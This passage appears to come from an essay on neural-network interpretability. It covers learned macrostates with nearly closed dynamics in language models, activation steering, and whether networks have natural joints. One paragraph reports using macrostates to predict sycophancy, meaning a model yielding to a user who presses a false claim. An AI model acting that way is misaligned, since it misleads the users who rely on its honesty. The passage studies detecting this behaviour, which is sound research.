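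In causal abstraction, we start with an algorithm and look for it in the network. We can also start with the network and look for a few quantities that change in a regular way, as physicists do when they describe a gas by its temperature and pressure instead of tracking each molecule.

The two pairs of water tanks that illustrated near decomposability have such quantities. If M and N are the average temperatures of the two pairs, the first average a minute later is:

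M + 0.02 (N − M)

A similar rule holds for N. Because these rules contain nothing but the two averages, physicists would say that the averages have closed dynamics.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory*, look for quantities of this kind in language models. Let xₜ be the activations of one middle layer for all tokens up to token t. An encoder f compresses them into a list of 128 numbers, the macrostate zₜ, and a predictor T estimates the next macrostate from the current one:

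zₜ = f(xₜ)

zₜ₊₁ ≈ T(zₜ)

The dynamics are nearly closed if knowing all the activations xₜ would hardly improve the prediction. Training adjusts f and T to reduce the prediction error and leaves the language model unchanged.

Predictability alone is a poor goal, because an encoder that always gave the same 128 numbers would be perfectly predictable and useless. To avoid this, Ustaomeroglu and Qu compare each prediction with the output of a second encoder, a copy that is slowly updated to match the first. Earlier work on other kinds of data found that this method can avoid producing a constant output.

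In every combination of model and dataset tested, the macrostates predicted their own next values better than raw activations or sparse autoencoder latents did. This is unsurprising, because the encoder was trained to make them predictable in this way. The information the macrostates give about the model's behaviour is better evidence that they are useful.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu sorted the macrostates of GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, into 12 groups as the model solved mathematics problems. Another language model read typical passages and named the groups. The groups corresponded to phases such as setting up a problem, transforming an expression and checking a result, and the model usually stayed in one phase for several tokens. With groups based on raw activations, the model switched between groups much more often, and the groups mostly reflected individual words.

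To measure how much of the reasoning the macrostates capture, one language model described a solution from its text and another described it only from the sequence of macrostates. A panel of models then rated the similarity of the descriptions from 1 to 10. The average was 5.7 for the macrostates, 4.9 for a sparse autoencoder variant designed to account for token order, and 3.5 for an ordinary sparse autoencoder. These ratings compare descriptions written by language models, so they are only a rough guide to what happens inside the network.

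The macrostates also helped to predict sycophancy from only the first 5 to 10 per cent of a response. Sycophancy here means that a model gives in to a user who presses a false claim or an opposing view. Macrostates learned without labels did only moderately well, and the best results came from an encoder that Ustaomeroglu and Qu had also trained on examples labelled as sycophantic or not.

The steering experiments give causal evidence. When asked to add the numbers from 1 to 11, the model normally added them one at a time. Pushing its activations towards the macrostates for recalling a formula made it use n(n + 1)/2 instead. Pushing the model towards resolving ambiguities had the expected effect on 30 of 33 other prompts, compared with 20 for the best steering with a sparse autoencoder. However, the model always used the formula for the numbers from 1 to 61, and no steering could make it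 add them one by one. Steering can apparently select among methods the model might have used anyway.

A macrostate summarises a whole layer's activity over the text so far. It is therefore a level of description, like an algorithm, and the phases it reveals are stages of a solution. The description doesn't specify which neurons or heads carry out a phase, or how. It could be accurate even if the network's parts had no clear grouping, just as a gas has a temperature whether or not its molecules form clusters.

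### Does a network have joints?

If several descriptions pass the same tests, could one of them still be the right one? In 2025, Sharkey's group described the goal of decomposition as "carving neural networks at their joints", a phrase that Williams and colleagues quote. The phrase, which goes back to Plato, suggests that a network has natural divisions that researchers discover rather than choose.

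Ayonrinde and Jaburi defend a version of this view. A trained network gives correct answers to new inputs, which it can do only if it has learned structure that reflects regularities in the data. An explanation should describe this structure, and an account that only matches the network's outputs may not do so. They call the ideal explanation of a network's behaviour in terms of its own learned structures the "ur-explanation", and they argue that there is only one. Other explanations are faithful to the extent that their intermediate steps match the network's activations layer by layer.

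This is a good argument that some explanations are better than others, but a weaker argument that a single one is best. A complete copy of a network would match it perfectly at every layer but wouldn't explain anything. So an explanation also has to be simple, and people can disagree about how much accuracy to give up for simplicity.

Bushnaq and colleagues have a more practical reason to look for the network's own mechanisms. When a substitute model imitates the network with a different kind of calculation, researchers can't easily tell how to edit the original weights, or how the network will behave on data unlike the data they studied. Bushnaq and colleagues split the weights into pieces to avoid this problem. They say that pieces meeting all the method's conditions would be strong candidates for the network's "ground truth" mechanisms, but add in a footnote that one would first have to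 accept that such mechanisms exist outside toy models. Success in toy models can't settle whether they do, because researchers already know which mechanisms to expect there.

Williams and colleagues see no reason to expect a single correct decomposition, because the most important division depends on what researchers want to do. They recommend explanatory pluralism, the view that understanding a system often requires several models that divide it in different ways. They would judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention.

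The work on macrostates fits this view. The encoder trained without labels produced a readable description of mathematical reasoning, but an encoder trained to predict sycophancy did so better. Ustaomeroglu and Qu compare this to physics, where the same material needs one description for how it flows and another for how it stretches.

Pluralists can still reject someone's favourite description, because a purpose can determine which question we ask but not whether the network passes the test. For example, they don't have to accept the algorithm that Sutter, Minder and colleagues fitted to untrained models. It fails their standard because the map between the two stops working when the names change, and because the algorithm doesn't help us understand a model that can't do the task.

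Both sides could also agree that descriptions with different amounts of detail can be true together. For example, "it adds three numbers" is compatible with "it adds x and y, then z", because the second says more about how the network does what the first describes. But "it adds y and z first" conflicts with "it adds x and y first". If the network combines x and y into a single value and has no other access to either number, no later layer can recover y to add it to z. The claim that it adds y and z first is then false, whatever purpose the description serves.

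A place where several inputs merge into one value in this way is a good candidate for a joint. Such places are less likely in transformers, because the residual stream often keeps the separate inputs available to later layers even after one layer has combined them. Experiments are needed to find out whether a large language model has many such places, and the answer may differ from one behaviour to another.
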